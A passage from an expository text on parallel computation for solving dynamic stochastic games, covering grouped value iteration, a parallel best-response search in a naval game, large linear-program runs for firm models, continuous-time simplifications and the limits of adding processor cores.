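Judd and Schmedders point out in *Finding All Solutions to Dynamic Stochastic Games* that many games have this structure. The structure lets them replace a system of more than a million equations with a sequence of systems of 100 to 1,000 equations each.

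Even if some states can recur, a program can group together states that can all reach each other, solve the groups from the end backwards, and iterate only within each group. *A new efficient parallel hierarchical value iteration algorithm using dynamic processor distribution* (Hafidi, Nachaoui and Daoui, 2026) does this for Markov decision processes and takes the size of each group into account when assigning processor threads. Its reported running times are shorter than those of traditional methods. Grouping would help little in the poker tournament, where chips can move back and forth between the players until one drops out.

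### Dividing a best-response search

The best-response search in the naval game with private strengths can also run on several cores, but it splits the work by action instead of by state. In Ganzfried's parallel version, each core takes one of the player's first actions and examines everything that can follow it. The test, with a hostility threshold of 100, searched for the best response of a weak blue ship, which has nine first actions.

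The parallel search was 4.4 times as fast as the sequential one when both ignored transitions with a probability below 0.00001. When neither ignored any transitions, the parallel search finished in 26.55 hours and the sequential one had not finished after 45 hours, so the parallel search was at least 1.7 times as fast.

Ganzfried explains that dividing the search by first action helps less if some first actions lead to much larger searches than others. If the cores lost no time in other ways, a speedup of 4.4 means that the largest of the nine searches took about 23% of the work, compared with 11% if all were equal. Dividing the search again after the second action would give 81 smaller pieces, which are easier to balance. Ganzfried also formulates an optimisation problem for distributing the cores, but the experiments use only the simpler division by first action.

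The searches for different players and strengths are independent too. The four players have 9 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 30 first actions between them, and each player has two possible strengths, so up to 60 cores could be used at once. Ganzfried also removed the earlier program's unsound stopping rule. This version of the game lasts at most 13 periods, so one full-length search is enough.

### Running times in economics

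The method of Yeltekin and colleagues resembles the iteration on sets of payoffs described earlier. In each round it solves one linear program for every combination of a state, a joint action and a direction in which to measure the set. The linear programs are independent because they all use the sets from the previous round, so even a game with very few states can use hundreds of cores. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and how many machines to own.

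| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | 27 |
| Linear programs per round | over 19 million | almost 1 billion |
| Rounds | 82 | 72 |
| Cores | 640 | 8,000 |
| Running time | 3.2 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Cores × running time | 34 hours | 5,067 hours |

The two runs solved different problems, so these figures do not measure how the speed-up changes with the number of cores. Each core solved about 12,700 linear programs per second in the first run and 3,900 in the second, but the programs for three firms are larger. With the third firm, the total core time rose by a factor of about 150, even though each firm could own at most two machines instead of three and had 61 output levels to choose from instead of 91.

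Graphics processors have thousands of small cores that perform the same operations on different numbers. In *Tapping the Supercomputer Under Your Desk*, Aldrich, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2010) used one to make value iteration about 200 times as fast on a simple business cycle model. Stage games of equal size with a fixed number of fictitious play iterations would suit such hardware well. But the business cycle model was not a game, so its states had no payoff tables for joint actions, and VI-FP may not speed up as much.

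Changing the model can save more time than adding cores. Suppose each of N firms can move to one of K levels in a period. To compute an expected continuation value, the program may have to add up Kᴺ terms. Doraszelski and Judd instead let time run continuously, so that two firms almost never change level at the same instant, and the sum has only (K − 1)N terms. With ten firms and three levels, the number of terms falls from 59,049 to 20.

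Doraszelski and Judd (2018) achieve a similar reduction in computation by having firms move in random order instead of simultaneously. With more than a few firms, their model of competition in product quality is orders of magnitude faster to solve this way, and its equilibria are practically the same as with simultaneous moves.

### What more cores cannot fix

The work can grow much faster than the number of cores dividing it. If the poker tournament had four players sharing the same 45 units of chips, it would have C(44, 3) = 13,244 states, 14 times as many as with three players. A fifth player would raise the number to 135,751. Each stage game would also be larger. Four hands can finish in 75 orders, including ties, compared with 13 for three hands, and the table of card probabilities would grow from about 11 million entries to 2.6 billion.

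The rounds also have to run one after another. If the 16 processors in the 2009 experiments divided the states evenly, each solved 60 games in a two-hour round, or about one every two minutes. Even with a processor for every state, 20 rounds would then take at least 40 minutes.

More cores also don't make the values converge. A parallel Jacobi scheme produces the same values as a sequential one, so on the two-state game it goes through the same cycle in less time. The hardness results still apply too. If the number of steps an algorithm needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game, dividing those steps among polynomially many cores doesn't change that. Kurz and colleagues leave games with cycles to future work and name multiple equilibria as one of the difficulties.
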